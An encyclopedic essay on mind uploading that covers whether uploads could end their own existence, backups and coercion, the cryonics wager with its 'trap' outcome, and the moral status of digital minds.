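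The story does have to be coherent. The officer's setting in "White Christmas" is probably physically impossible, though slower versions of the same cruelty are not. *Permutation City* has a similar weakness. In one experiment, Durham computes a Copy's mental states in the wrong order, and the Copy doesn't notice. The novel bases its theory of the universe on this result. The essay *Dust* objects that nobody could calculate the Copy's final state, complete with memories, without first calculating the states that led to it. When Egan answered a list of readers' questions almost thirteen years after the novel was published, the first was about this experiment. The problem does not affect the prologue, which needs only an upload and an owner who can edit its software.

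Stories can also test moral intuitions. Most people who watch "Black Museum" feel that the hologram matters, whatever they thought about software beforehand. But an actor plays the hologram and the script makes it clear that he is in pain, so viewers are reacting to a mind that the writer has declared conscious. Their reaction is evidence of how people would feel about a conscious upload, but not of whether a real upload would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

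Above all, stories are not evidence of how likely any of this is. Six of the seven works in the table show someone holding uploads captive or exploiting them, but writers choose disasters because a well-run afterlife, where people enjoy themselves and leave when they have had enough, has very little plot. Even "San Junipero" gets its drama from whether Kelly will go there, and it ends soon after she does.

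Hopeful stories can mislead too. At the end of the BBC series *Years and Years* (2019), a dying activist has her mind uploaded, and her family gathers round a speaker to find out whether she will talk to them. The series ends without showing who would pay for the servers. Vanderbeke thinks sympathy for the character helps persuade the audience to accept a questionable technology.

Prisco offers a useful response to the horror stories by comparing uploading to the Internet. Someone could once have written a frightening article predicting that criminals would use the Internet to find victims and set off bombs. Those predictions would have been right, but he thinks the Internet has still done much more good than harm. He suggests imagining ordinary successes as well as disasters, such as a cancer patient who wakes from a preserved brain and meets her grandchildren. The comparison is a good reply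 to anyone who treats a list of possible abuses as a forecast. It is less convincing about the worst cases, such as being trapped in a simulation for a thousand years, which have no equivalent on the Internet.

Readers don't always recognize the warning. In the MetaFilter discussion of "Lena", the novelist Charles Stross wrote that he gets fan mail from people who think his book *Accelerando* describes a utopia, and pointed out that 99.9% of humanity is extinct by the end of it.

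## Could an uploaded person end its own existence?

An upload could end its own existence only if the people who built or ran its computer had given it a command to shut itself down. Without one, its actions in the simulated world might have no effect on the program computing its brain, because other software determines the results of those actions. In *Permutation City*, the original man disables his Copy's exit, but a builder could just as easily leave one out. The operator can always stop the upload by cutting the power.

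In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists the controls he would want as an upload, including the ability to pause himself "for as long as I want (or permanently)". An operator could easily provide a pause, but it isn't final.

### Pausing, stopping and deleting

| Action | What remains | Can someone bring the upload back? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The exact state of the mind | Yes, from the same moment |
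| Stop | The last saved file | Yes, from the last save |
| Delete one instance | Other instances and older saved files | Yes, but without whatever only that instance remembered |
| Delete every instance and saved file | Nothing | No |

An instance would experience nothing after any of these unless somebody restarted it. A pause is permanent only if everyone who ever holds the file leaves it alone. An upload that only wanted its present suffering to stop might accept that risk, but one that feared what a future owner might do to it would want every copy deleted.

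An uploaded person might never be able to confirm that all its copies were gone, and it could not check after deleting itself. Copying a file need not leave any mark on the original, and searching one machine cannot rule out a copy on another. Even an honest operator could be wrong about whether any copies remained, because the clinic might still have the first scan or an engineer might have kept a test copy.

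### What could stand in the way

The builders of a simulation could include an exit command, so leaving it out is a choice. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, imagines a company that keeps its residents from leaving because they are profitable. He adds that a ban on leaving could also be well meant. It might protect most residents but trap someone revived from the distant past, who would probably be very different from them.

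People who write laws to protect uploads may not think to include a right to end one's own existence. George Dvorsky's list of rights for humanlike digital minds, in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, includes a right not to be shut down against one's will but no explicit right to shut oneself down. His "right of self-determination" or his right to access one's own source code might cover it, but a court could read either more narrowly.

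Backups are harder to classify. Any computer file can be backed up, but somebody has to decide to keep the copies, usually for good reasons. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend that developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems, preferably including the full state of each instance when it ends. The aim is to let future people revive these systems and give them better lives. If operators did the same for uploads, any upload that ended its own existence could be revived, even though the policy was meant kindly.

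An operator with a backup could also use it to change the upload's mind. Christiano points out that an attacker could save a snapshot of him and try a billion different inputs until one produced the desired response. Suppose an upload asks to leave, and any one conversation has a probability p of talking it out of the request. If the operator restores the same snapshot before each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n conversations works is

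1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading a fresh copy of the person to stay, 5,000 conversations would have a 99.3% chance of persuading at least one. Software running 10,000 times faster than real time could hold 5,000 hour-long conversations, one after another, in half an hour of outside time. The operator could then keep an instance that agreed to stay and delete the rest. That instance would remember only one conversation and think it had changed its mind freely.

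Unknown copies are a technical obstacle, because an upload can't delete a file it doesn't know about. Such copies can exist because someone stole the upload's files or copied them without permission.

Finally, an operator could leave the exit in place but edit the upload so that it never wanted to use it. In principle this could be done to any mind stored as software, but somebody has to choose to do it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against harmful edits in general by letting an earlier saved state of the mind observe the results and veto them. This fits badly with an exit because the saved state is itself a backup, and someone would have to run it to get its opinion. It would also have no first-hand knowledge of whatever had since made the upload want to leave.

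### Could encryption make an exit final?

Christiano proposes that uploads could protect themselves, even from people who have their files, with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a technique that scrambles a program so that it still works but outsiders can't usefully read or alter its contents. He would scramble the upload together with a comfortable virtual home that it controlled. Whoever had the file could choose whether to run it, but could not edit the person inside or force experiences on them.

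This would currently slow the program by a factor of something like ten billion. Christiano thinks that better methods might reduce the factor to 2, but that 10 or 10,000 is also quite plausible. Scrambling also does nothing to stop someone from running an old file again, so he adds a tamper-resistant chip outside the upload:

1. The chip holds a secret key and a counter, k.
2. Whenever an input x arrives for the upload, the chip signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k.
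3. The upload's program accepts the input only if the signature is valid and k matches the step it has reached.

Suppose an operator restores a file from step 500 and wants to try a new conversation. The program needs a signature for step 500, but the chip has already signed an input with that number and will never sign another. The operator could still replay the original inputs with their old signatures, so the upload would live through the same events again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, replaying somebody's worst day would harm them even though nothing new happened.

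With this design, an uploaded person could exit by having the chip's key destroyed. No protected copy could then run past the last signed step, wherever it was stored, so nobody would need to find every file. But an accident that destroyed the chip would have the same effect, since the backups would be useless without it. A spare chip with the same key would prevent that, but it would also let someone run a second copy.

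The chip's makers could have kept the key. Christiano writes that the critical ingredient is "me trusting someone on the outside". He thinks quantum computers could probably remove the need for that trust, and gives his rough idea at least an 85% chance of working. Neither approach would protect copies made before the upload started using it, including the original scan.

### Would ending one instance be a death?

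Suppose an upload splits into two instances and one of them ends itself half an hour later. On some views of identity, this is much less serious than a death. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) quotes Parfit's comparison with a medicine that causes brief amnesia. Someone who takes it is awake and thinking for the last half hour before falling asleep, but remembers none of it the next day. People don't usually think of the end of that half hour as a death, and the upload would lose about as much.

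In *A Response* (1987), even Parfit admits that he finds it far easier to believe that dying while his replica lives on would be nearly as bad as ordinary death than to believe otherwise.

The comparison also gets weaker as the instance lives longer. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious AI destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a five-month-old backup. She has lost some memories and must retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, she would lose more, and if it dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death could become a matter of degree. He also asks, without answering, whether it would be suicide if the restored Shriya became severely depressed and ended her life in the hope that somebody would restore her from before the depression.

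How much is lost when an upload ends depends on how much it has experienced since its last backup. An upload that runs 10,000 times faster than real time and was backed up yesterday has lived 27 years since, so an operator would be badly wrong to call its end the loss of a day's memories.

An essay from Carboncopies, an organization that supports research on brain emulation, treats a person as a type and each running copy as a token, much as Walker does. On its account, identical copies represent different types once they diverge, so ending one would then lose something that no other copy had. If people are more like novels, as Goldwater thinks uploading requires, a person could continue as long as any copy did. Losing one copy would then be less serious, but ending one's own existence would be much harder because every copy would have to end.

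The theories that make uploading an escape from death also make backups an obstacle to ending one's existence. If running a file can bring a dead woman back, running it again can bring her back after she has chosen to die. If the file can only produce somebody else, she ceases to exist when her own instance ends, though that might not comfort her much, since the new person would remember her life and might face the same misery.

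A complete exit is also difficult if another instance wants to stay. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a duel between two people who came from one original, and asks whether a death would be murder or suicide. He uses the case to show how strange it is to say the two still make up one person. If they are separate people, neither has the right to delete the other. One instance might reasonably demand the deletion of its own files, but the original scan is a harder case because the other instance may rely on it as a backup.

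### Should every upload have a guaranteed exit?

The main argument for an exit that no operator could remove is autonomy. The upload has to live its life, perhaps for thousands of years, so its opinion of whether that life is worth continuing should count for more than anyone else's. An exit would also let uploads escape abuse that the police couldn't stop because nobody else knew about it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly, inside a computer.

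The option to end its own existence would help even an upload that never used it. A company that made money from the upload's work or fees would lose that income if the upload chose to die, so it would have a reason to keep the upload's life bearable. That incentive would do little to restrain someone who could replace the upload with a fresh copy.

One argument against letting an upload end its own existence is that its despair might be temporary, or have an unusual cause that engineers could fix, such as a badly modelled hormone. The upload could then lose centuries of good life because of a software fault.

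Coercion is another danger. An operator who wanted to save electricity, but could not legally delete a customer, might make the customer miserable until they asked to be deleted. The operator could also restore a snapshot and try thousands of conversations until one produced the request, a method that would work equally well for persuading an upload to stay. The operator would then have a record of a request that looked voluntary. A command that erased every copy would also be dangerous, because a bug or a hacker could set it off.

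These are good reasons to make an exit slow and hard to trigger by accident, but not to refuse one altogether. An upload that is wrongly allowed to leave could lose a long and happy life, but keeping one that should have been let go could mean centuries of misery. A delay with proper help makes a mistaken exit less likely, and it adds little suffering for an upload that should be let go, provided that the delay is short as the upload experiences it.

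An exit on request would not help an upload too damaged to ask. According to BioEdge, Sandberg argues that if it is wrong to switch off a biological human in some condition, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He worries that researchers could end up with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources. io9 quotes him asking whether to "store it indefinitely" when an emulation's existence is not worth experiencing. Storage would at least stop the suffering while people worked on a repair.

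### How long should an upload have to wait?

A waiting period is the obvious way to prevent hasty decisions, but the law would have to specify whether it meant calendar time or time as the upload experiences it. If an upload ran 10,000 times faster than ordinary time, as in Story's example, a wait of 15 calendar days would last about 411 years for the upload.

The law should therefore count the days as the upload experiences them. But at the same ratio, 15 of the upload's days would take only 2 minutes and 10 seconds outside. In that time, no human could talk to the upload, look for faults in the emulation or find out whether anyone had pressured it. The simplest solution is to slow the upload to ordinary speed as soon as it asks to end its existence, so that 15 days for the upload are also 15 days for the people outside.

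The upload might not know whether the operator had slowed it down, since it would see only the clocks the operator showed it. A protected program could count its own steps instead. If each step covers a millisecond of brain time, 15 days is about 1.3 billion steps, after which the program could carry out the exit automatically. The operator could freeze the count only by freezing the upload too, and the upload would not suffer while frozen.

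Restoring an old file would be a more serious problem. An operator could wait until day 14, restart the upload from a copy saved before its request, and set the count back to zero. The upload could live through the same fortnight many times without knowing it. A waiting period therefore needs something like Christiano's chip, or it gives a dishonest operator two more weeks to interfere.

Pausing the upload for the whole waiting period would spare it any distress, but it would defeat the purpose, because a paused mind can't reconsider. It would be better to let the upload spend the time somewhere comfortable, with people it trusts. Nobody should edit its mind without its consent during that time. Otherwise, the person who confirmed or withdrew the request at the end might not be the one who made it.

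### Guardians, renewals and pauses

An independent guardian, such as a court, a charity or a trusted friend, could hold the power to delete an upload if its operator refused to. But a friend could die, a charity could go bankrupt, and either could lose the key needed to delete the upload. An operator could also deceive the guardian by presenting a copy edited to be cheerful while keeping the original elsewhere.

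Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a private computer, report any crime it found, and then discard its other memories of the visit. The inspector's source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. It could also run as fast as the uploads it was protecting, which no human guardian could do. But it could inspect only the computers it knew about, and the same encryption that protects an upload from its operator might keep the inspector from finding uploads held captive.

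With periodic renewal of consent, an upload would run only if it had recently agreed to continue. This would help an upload that could no longer ask for anything, because its silence would stop it. A missed renewal should pause the upload rather than delete it, though, since someone who was distracted or cut off might want to go on living.

Asking an upload to renew its consent to keep running would not protect it if operators could edit it to agree, or keep restarting it from a moment when it was sure to say yes. The scan in the short story "Lena" is excited every time it wakes up, so it would pass a consent check made right after each restart. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that if the market rewarded compliance, a compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited class, whose members might all sincerely agree to continue.

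A right to be paused on request avoids many of these problems. Pausing would give immediate relief, and a hasty choice would not be fatal. Outsiders would also have time to investigate or repair whatever was wrong. The upload could ask someone to wake it on a certain date, or only after a particular problem had been solved.

An uploaded person who asked to be shut down would depend on the operator to honour the request, and the file would still exist afterwards. Over a few centuries, the file might pass to a bankrupt company's creditors, a government or a thief. The person could leave instructions that nobody should ever restart them, but if someone ignored those instructions, the person would find out only after being restarted.

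## Does the risk of being trapped make uploading a bad bet?

People who pay for brain preservation have something to lose if they could wake up in a life that is worse than death and that they cannot end. They often say otherwise, because the alternative to preservation is certain death. Preservation might still be a good bet if such a life is unlikely enough, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely it is.

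The argument that there is nothing to lose comes from cryonics. It matters for uploading because whoever revives a stored brain may do so by scanning it and running a model of it. Most of the biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues expected this to be the first revival method available.

### The argument that you can't lose

Ettinger made the argument in *The Prospect of Immortality*. If science never learns to revive frozen people, they stay dead, as they would have in a grave. If it does, they may live for centuries. In a passage that Story quotes, Ettinger wrote that the prize was so enormous that "even slender odds would be worth embracing". In the language of game theory, preservation *weakly dominates* refusal, which means that it never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better:

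| | Revival never happens | Revival happens |
|---|---|---|
| Choose preservation | Dead | Alive, perhaps for centuries |
| Refuse preservation | Dead | Dead |

The table leaves out the price, which Story puts at $80,000 or more. Many advocates think this hardly matters, just as a few dollars would hardly matter to someone with a real chance of winning trillions.

The ethicist David Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, presents the argument for cryonics as an improved version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they would gain everything if right and lose nothing if wrong. Shaw replaces heaven with revival, and a life of religious observance with $80,000. He says that if cryonics fails, such as because the storage company goes bankrupt, a future government forbids revival, or civilization collapses, the customer is no worse off than if they had been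 cremated. Apart from money, he thinks the main thing a customer might lose is a place in heaven, and he considers that risk worth taking.

Ole Martin Moen argues in *The case for cryonics* that even a small chance of success can make preservation rational, because burial and cremation offer none. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance at 85% or higher for someone preserved in good condition, assuming revival technology arrives roughly as expected. His table of outcomes lists only "live" and "die", and he says his estimate leaves out dystopian futures, the ones someone afraid of being trapped would most want to know about.

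### Story's missing outcome

Story's 2024 paper in the journal *Bioethics* adds the outcome that these tables leave out, the trap situation, in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person cannot end it. Some people are already in this situation, and Story mentions patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners being slowly tortured to death. His objection assumes that some lives are worse than death, and he notes that all the major philosophical accounts of why death is bad allow for this.

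Preserved people are vulnerable because they depend on strangers for a very long time. The organization that accepts a brain may no longer have it when revival becomes possible. The body of James Bedford, who died in 1967 and was the first person preserved, has already moved from one organization to another. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, the Life Extension Society took ownership of his body, but the cryonics organization Alcor now cares for it.

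In one of Story's examples, a company won't let its profitable residents leave. It uploads a preserved person, who finds life in its virtual world unbearably tedious. The company runs the world at 10,000 times normal speed for 50 years, so the person experiences 500,000 years of tedium.

Story does not think people should worry about every nightmare they can imagine. It is logically possible that everyone already lives in a simulation whose creators plan to torture cryonics customers for billions of years, but this is an idle possibility because no evidence supports it. He calls the company's virtual world a live possibility because many respectable theories of mind allow for uploading and greedy companies already run virtual worlds that some people find tedious. Another live possibility is that researchers revive someone from the past and subject them to painful studies, since people sometimes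 harm others when it is useful.

Running an upload 10,000 times faster takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so the greedy company in the example would do it only if it earned enough from the upload to cover the cost. The example is therefore easier to believe if the upload has to work, as in "Lena", than if it is merely a bored resident. But a person from the distant past might not be a very useful worker.

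Story's paper claims only that if a trap is a live possibility, however unlikely, preservation can turn out much worse than refusal and so does not weakly dominate it. He accepts that preservation might still be a good risky bet, but he thinks its supporters would have to show that traps are unlikely. He was more pessimistic in his first version of the argument, a 2022 article for the Prindle Institute, which called refusal "arguably the safer and better option". That goes further than his argument supports, because a safer option is not always a better one.

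Pascal's wager faces a similar objection, that a different god might punish people for making the bet. Shaw thinks cryonics avoids this problem because a customer can believe in any god they like. But the people who control revival would have much the same power over a customer as a god would, and the customer cannot know in advance what those people will be like.

### Would anyone revive people only to mistreat them?

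Ettinger thought that people who disliked the future could end their lives or "climb back into the freezer". Shaw says something similar about immortals who get bored. Someone who is trapped does not have that option. Story adds that even people who are free to end their lives may be unable to bring themselves to do it. A revived person could therefore be worse off than if they had stayed dead, even without being trapped.

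It is more reasonable to hope that a society able to revive the dead would also be kinder than ours. Story replies that nobody can know this, and that even a kind society could trap someone by accident, for example through a well-meant ban on suicide. Tena Thau asks in *Cryonics for all?* (2020) whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it. Thau argues that beneficence supports such policies, and that the most serious objection is that the people who carry out the revivals might harm those they revive. This objection is especially strong against compulsory cryonics. If a government preserved a billion people and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up in a trap, it should expect 100,000 of them to be trapped, including people who had never wanted to take the risk.

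Another reply is that nobody would have a reason to torture the people they revived. The LessWrong forum post *recreational cryonics* makes a version of this argument about artificial intelligence. An AI with no concern for human values would probably have no interest in human suffering either, so it would use its computers for something else. But the post says this does not settle what a society of humanlike agents would do, since they might take an interest in the people they revived.

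In another LessWrong discussion, *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one participant calls such scenarios absurd but changes their mind after reading the replies. Other participants suggest that future people might punish their ancestors for eating meat, or use the first preserved brains for practice. Someone might also put brain scans online, where children learning to program could run them and search companies could make them read every page on the Internet. These examples show that people could mistreat uploads deliberately or through carelessness. They do not show that this is likely, and the participant who changed their mind still had no idea how probable it was.

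The best reason for optimism is that reviving someone takes effort. An indifferent society would leave the brains in storage, so anyone who woke up would probably have been revived by someone who cared about them. Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients* gives some support for this. It predicts that society will develop molecular nanotechnology for its own reasons, but says that developing robots able to work inside frozen tissue might require help from the cryonics community. If so, the first people able to repair a frozen brain might be the ones who most wanted the patient to have a good life.

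This is less reassuring for uploads, because the effort needed for revival would protect people from indifferent strangers only until the scan was finished. A caring team might spend years scanning one brain, but someone who had done none of that work could then copy the file and run it.

### Can you judge a life you can't imagine?

Story's other objection is that nobody is in a good position to say whether revival would benefit them. It relies on the concept of a *transformative experience*, which the philosopher L. A. Paul developed in a 2014 book. Such an experience teaches you what something is like, which you could not have known beforehand, and changes what you care about. Having a first child is a typical example. Someone who wants to travel the world may think a baby would spoil their life, but after becoming a parent they may no longer mind travelling less.

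Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Story compares a customer today to someone from 400 BC trying to decide whether they would like living in the modern United States. They might do very well there, but they would have no idea beforehand what life was like or what they would come to want. Adjusting to the future could be a separate problem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) notes that life might be unbearable for someone without the mental or biological tools that people had developed by then.

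This makes it hard to judge how good a "good outcome" would be. The worst outcomes are easier to judge, since you don't need to understand a future culture to know that you would hate being tortured in it. The objection therefore weakens the case for preservation more than the case against it.

But the argument could also apply to many ordinary choices. Teenagers don't know what being 70 is like and will probably care about different things by then, but they still have good reason to look after their health. They can at least ask people who are 70, though, while there is no revived person for anyone considering cryonics to ask. Story accepts that someone could reasonably choose cryonics to find out what the future was like. Many customers give that reason, but being curious about the future is different from expecting it to be good for them.

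### How small would the risk have to be?

Suppose that a good outcome would give someone 1,000 good years, and that a trap would give them 500,000 years, each as bad as a good year is good. Count death as zero. If p is the chance of the good outcome and q is the chance of the trap, the expected value of preservation, measured in good years, is

1,000p − 500,000q.

If p is 5%, the good outcome adds 50 years to the expected value. The trap cancels this out when q is 50/500,000, or 1 in 10,000, and any higher chance makes preservation a bad bet. For any p, preservation has a negative expected value if the trap is more than 1/500 as likely as the good outcome.

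The result depends mostly on how fast the upload runs. If the company ran its virtual world at ordinary speed for the same 50 years, a trapped upload would live through only 50 bad years. A 5% chance of 1,000 good years would then outweigh even a 95% chance of being trapped.

The limit for q also depends on how bad the trapped years are. If each were ten times as bad as a good year is good, the limit would fall from 0.01% to 0.001%. If they were only mildly unpleasant, the limit would rise. The example also assumes only one instance of the person. More instances would mean more suffering, although the person deciding whether to be preserved might not regard all of it as their own.

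Nobody knows whether the real chance of being trapped is above or below 0.01%. People have often been cruel to those in their power, but nobody has ever revived a preserved person, so we have no data from which to calculate a rate.

The chance may also vary from person to person. Shao (2024), in *Cryonics Wager*, argues that cryonics is safer for talented, kind people who hold a weak view of personal identity. He concludes, paradoxically, that the people best suited to cryonics may be the least keen on it. Talent might not make an upload safer, however. A future society might treat a gifted person well, but a useful mind is also more tempting to copy and put to work, as "Lena" suggests.

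### Should half a million years count in full?

One way to stop very long lives from dominating the calculation is to give later years less weight. If the weight of a year falls continuously at a rate r, then N years are worth

(1 − e^(−rN)) / r.

The table shows how this changes the example. The last column shows how likely a trap would have to be to cancel out a 5% chance of the good outcome.

| How the years count | Good outcome, in years | Trap, in years | Chance of a trap that cancels the good outcome |
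|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% less per year experienced | 952 | 10,000 | 0.48% |
| 1% less per year experienced | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 1% less per calendar year | 100 | 393,000 | 0.0013% |
| Equally, up to a cap of 10,000 years | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

Discounting the upload's future years makes the trap matter much less. At 1% a year, no life can count for more than 100 years, however long it lasts, so the trap and the good outcome are almost equally important. But discounting is hard to justify here, because a person in pain suffers just as much in year 10,000 as in year 1.

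Discounting by calendar years has the opposite effect. The calendar-year row assumes that the good life runs at ordinary speed and that both lives start on the same date. The good life then takes 1,000 calendar years and loses most of its value, while the trap takes 50 and keeps most of its weight. People often discount the future because it might never arrive, and that reason applies to calendar time. Someone who discounts for that reason should therefore worry more about a fast trap.

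Capping the number of bad years that count also reduces the weight of the trap, but it has an unpleasant consequence. With a cap of 10,000 years, an operator who has already trapped someone for that long would do no further harm by keeping them for another 490,000.

Another option is to ignore very small chances altogether. *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager* sets the cutoff at about the chance of rolling four sixes in a row, or roughly 1 in 1,000, and says that below this no heaven could be good enough, and no hell bad enough, to matter. In the example above, this rule would keep the 5% chance of a good life but remove a 0.05% chance of a trap, even though the trap has five times the weight in the calculation.

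How much risk people ignore under the rule depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If there were 20 different kinds of trap, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, they would ignore every one, although together the traps would have a 1% chance. Supporters of cryonics also have to apply the rule consistently. Ettinger argued that slender odds are worth accepting when the prize is large enough, so anyone who agrees with him cannot ignore a trap just because it is unlikely.

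### Could you leave instructions?

The LessWrong discussion about outcomes worse than death began with a proposal for an "out-clause". Before being preserved, a customer would list the circumstances in which the organization should end their preservation, such as when a dictator's army is about to take over. The organization would act on early warning signs, before anyone dangerous could get hold of the brain. Nectome already offers a similar option. Its customers can ask to be cremated if the company is about to lose control of their bodies.

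Instructions like these could greatly improve the bet, even if following them often destroyed a brain unnecessarily. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 5% and the chance of a trap is 0.02%, so the expected value is 50 − 100, or −50 years. If following the instructions would destroy the brain in 90% of the futures that would have led to a trap, but also, by mistake, in 20% of the futures that would have gone well, the expected value becomes 40 − 10, or +30 years.

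However, the calculation assumes that the instructions would work equally well against every trap, and they would probably fail in the worst ones. Someone who wanted to torture an upload would ignore its wishes. The discussion also raises several less obvious problems:

- **Speed.** A coup or a sudden advance in AI could happen before the organization had time to act.
- **Law.** A later government might make it illegal to destroy a preserved person.
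- **Wording.** After many centuries, people might misread the instructions. Vague ones could also help a corrupt organization to do what it wanted.
- **Unexpected benefits.** A customer might ask for destruction after a nuclear war without knowing that the survivors would go on to build a good society.

One participant suggests asking the organization to delay revival instead, since conditions might improve. That would avoid destroying people unnecessarily, but somebody worse could find the brain while it is in storage.

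Customers cannot change their minds once they have been preserved. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* lets members revise their choices at any time while they are alive by completing a new form. People also disagree about which requests an organization should accept. An article from Biostasis leaves open whether members should be able to have themselves thawed and buried if their families cannot be preserved.

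Instructions about a brain would not protect an upload that already existed, because destroying the brain would leave the file untouched. A customer who is mainly afraid of uploading would do better to forbid scanning, although this too would depend on later owners respecting the customer's wishes. Cremation instead of preservation is much more reliable, because it leaves no brain to scan.

### What if someone gave up part of their life?

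So far the calculation has assumed that preservation would begin after a natural death, when the person had no more life to lose. In that case, doubts about whether the upload would be Ann reduce her expected gain from a good outcome and her expected loss from being trapped by the same proportion. They make the bet smaller but don't change whether it is good or bad.

The calculation is different if preservation means giving up some of her life. Let i be the chance that the upload would be Ann, and L the number of good years she would lose. Preservation is then in her interests only if

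i(1,000p − 500,000q) > L.

With p at 5% and q at 0.002%, the expression in brackets comes to 40 years. If Ann were certain that the upload would be her, this would outweigh the loss of 15 years. With i at 25%, it would be worth only 10 years, which is too little to make up for the loss. Uncertainty about identity reduces what she might gain, while the 15 years she would give up stay the same.

Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg consider this kind of trade for terminally ill people in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* (2017). Preserving someone before a disease destroys their brain might improve their chance of revival, but it would cost them the rest of their natural life. They argue that the trade is rational only if the remaining years, divided by the years the person might gain, come to less than the chance of success. For a 1% chance of 80 healthy years, the limit is 0.8 years. (The paper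 says eight years, which does not follow from its own rule.)

The rule doesn't account for the possibility of being trapped. A one-in-a-million chance of 500,000 bad years is an expected loss of half a year, which would lower the limit from 0.8 years to 0.3. At two in a million, the trade would be bad even for someone with only a day to live.

These arguments are about whether to preserve or upload people who have died or are dying. They give nobody a reason to end their life. Nobody has ever been revived after being preserved, so a person who died for this would be giving up a real life for a chance of revival that might be zero. Minerva and Sandberg themselves say that staying alive is probably a safer way to reach the future than cryonics. Fear of a digital hell is no reason to die either, because a person can refuse preservation and uploading without shortening their life. Anyone thinking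 about suicide, for any reason, should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

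## What would be owed to uploaded minds, and who could enforce it?

An upload's welfare would depend on the people who ran its computer and on any laws that restrained them. Philosophers have written a good deal about what those people would owe an upload, but less about who could make them comply. Several American states have already passed laws that might leave an upload with no rights to enforce.

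### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. A rock doesn't, so smashing one may wrong only its owner. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses two properties that might give a being moral status. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain, and sapience is a set of higher abilities such as self-awareness and acting on reasons. A mouse is sentient, so people need a good reason to hurt it. A normal adult human is both sentient and sapient, and a conscious upload would be too.

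Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, as Bostrom did in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001). A companion principle covers how a being came to exist, so an upload would not have lower moral status because engineers had made it.

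Someone who doubts that software can feel can accept all of this, because the principle applies only to beings with the same experiences. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who points out that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. An upload running on hardware that doesn't do this might feel nothing, and the principle would give it no status. Under the principle, being made of silicon doesn't justify mistreating a conscious upload, but we can't use the principle to determine whether an upload is conscious.

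Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that one being deserves more consideration than another only if there is some relevant difference between them. Having no experiences would be a relevant difference, but people have no reliable way to check whether an upload has experiences.

One response is to stop basing moral status on consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, so an unconscious upload with plans and friendships might still have some. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests that emulations could have a different moral status from humans for practical reasons, whether or not the emulations are conscious. One practical difference is that an operator can restore a deleted emulation from a copy. But it is hard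 to explain what is wrong with torturing an upload and then restoring it from yesterday's backup without mentioning what the upload felt.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) set a lower bar by assuming that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence gives it a non-negligible chance of having interests. This rule is more useful for people who must act before anyone settles the question of consciousness. If there were only a 1% chance that a company's 10,000 uploads could feel, tormenting all of them would cause as much expected suffering as tormenting 100 people.

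### Whose clock should count?

If an upload runs 1,000 times faster than a living brain, a headache that lasts one minute in outside time lasts nearly 17 hours for the upload. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. They don't argue for this principle, but the alternative is hard to believe. If outside time counted instead, every 1,000 years that Joe's copy spends alone in "White Christmas" would count as one minute of cruelty.

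They distinguish a fast upload from a person who misjudges the time. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race, but the brain's basic processes probably still run at about their usual speed. A faster computer fits more of the upload's mental life into each second.

The principle would change how courts and doctors treat uploads. If a court sentenced this upload to four years in prison and counted calendar time, the upload would experience 4,000 years. If the court counted the upload's time instead, the sentence would end after about a day and a half on the calendar. If a human and the upload were in equal pain and only one technician could help, the principle would favour helping the upload first, because it would experience each minute of delay as about 17 hours.

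People who are sure software feels nothing will reject that result, since speeding up a program without experiences adds no suffering. But anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the upload can feel would still have to help it first, because a tenth of 1,000 is 100. An operator could also make its customers' needs more urgent than everyone else's by buying faster computers. In an emergency, the technician could avoid the conflict by pausing the upload until the human has been treated. Mogensen's doubts about felt time are harder to avoid, because they apply even to minds that everyone agrees are conscious.

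### Experiments on minds that might feel

Researchers will probably emulate animals before humans, and they won't know whether the emulations can suffer. Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that, as a precaution, researchers should assume an emulation has every mental capacity the original could have had, and treat it as they should treat the original. In a passage quoted by Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse has "the same cruel impulse" as someone who pinches a real one.

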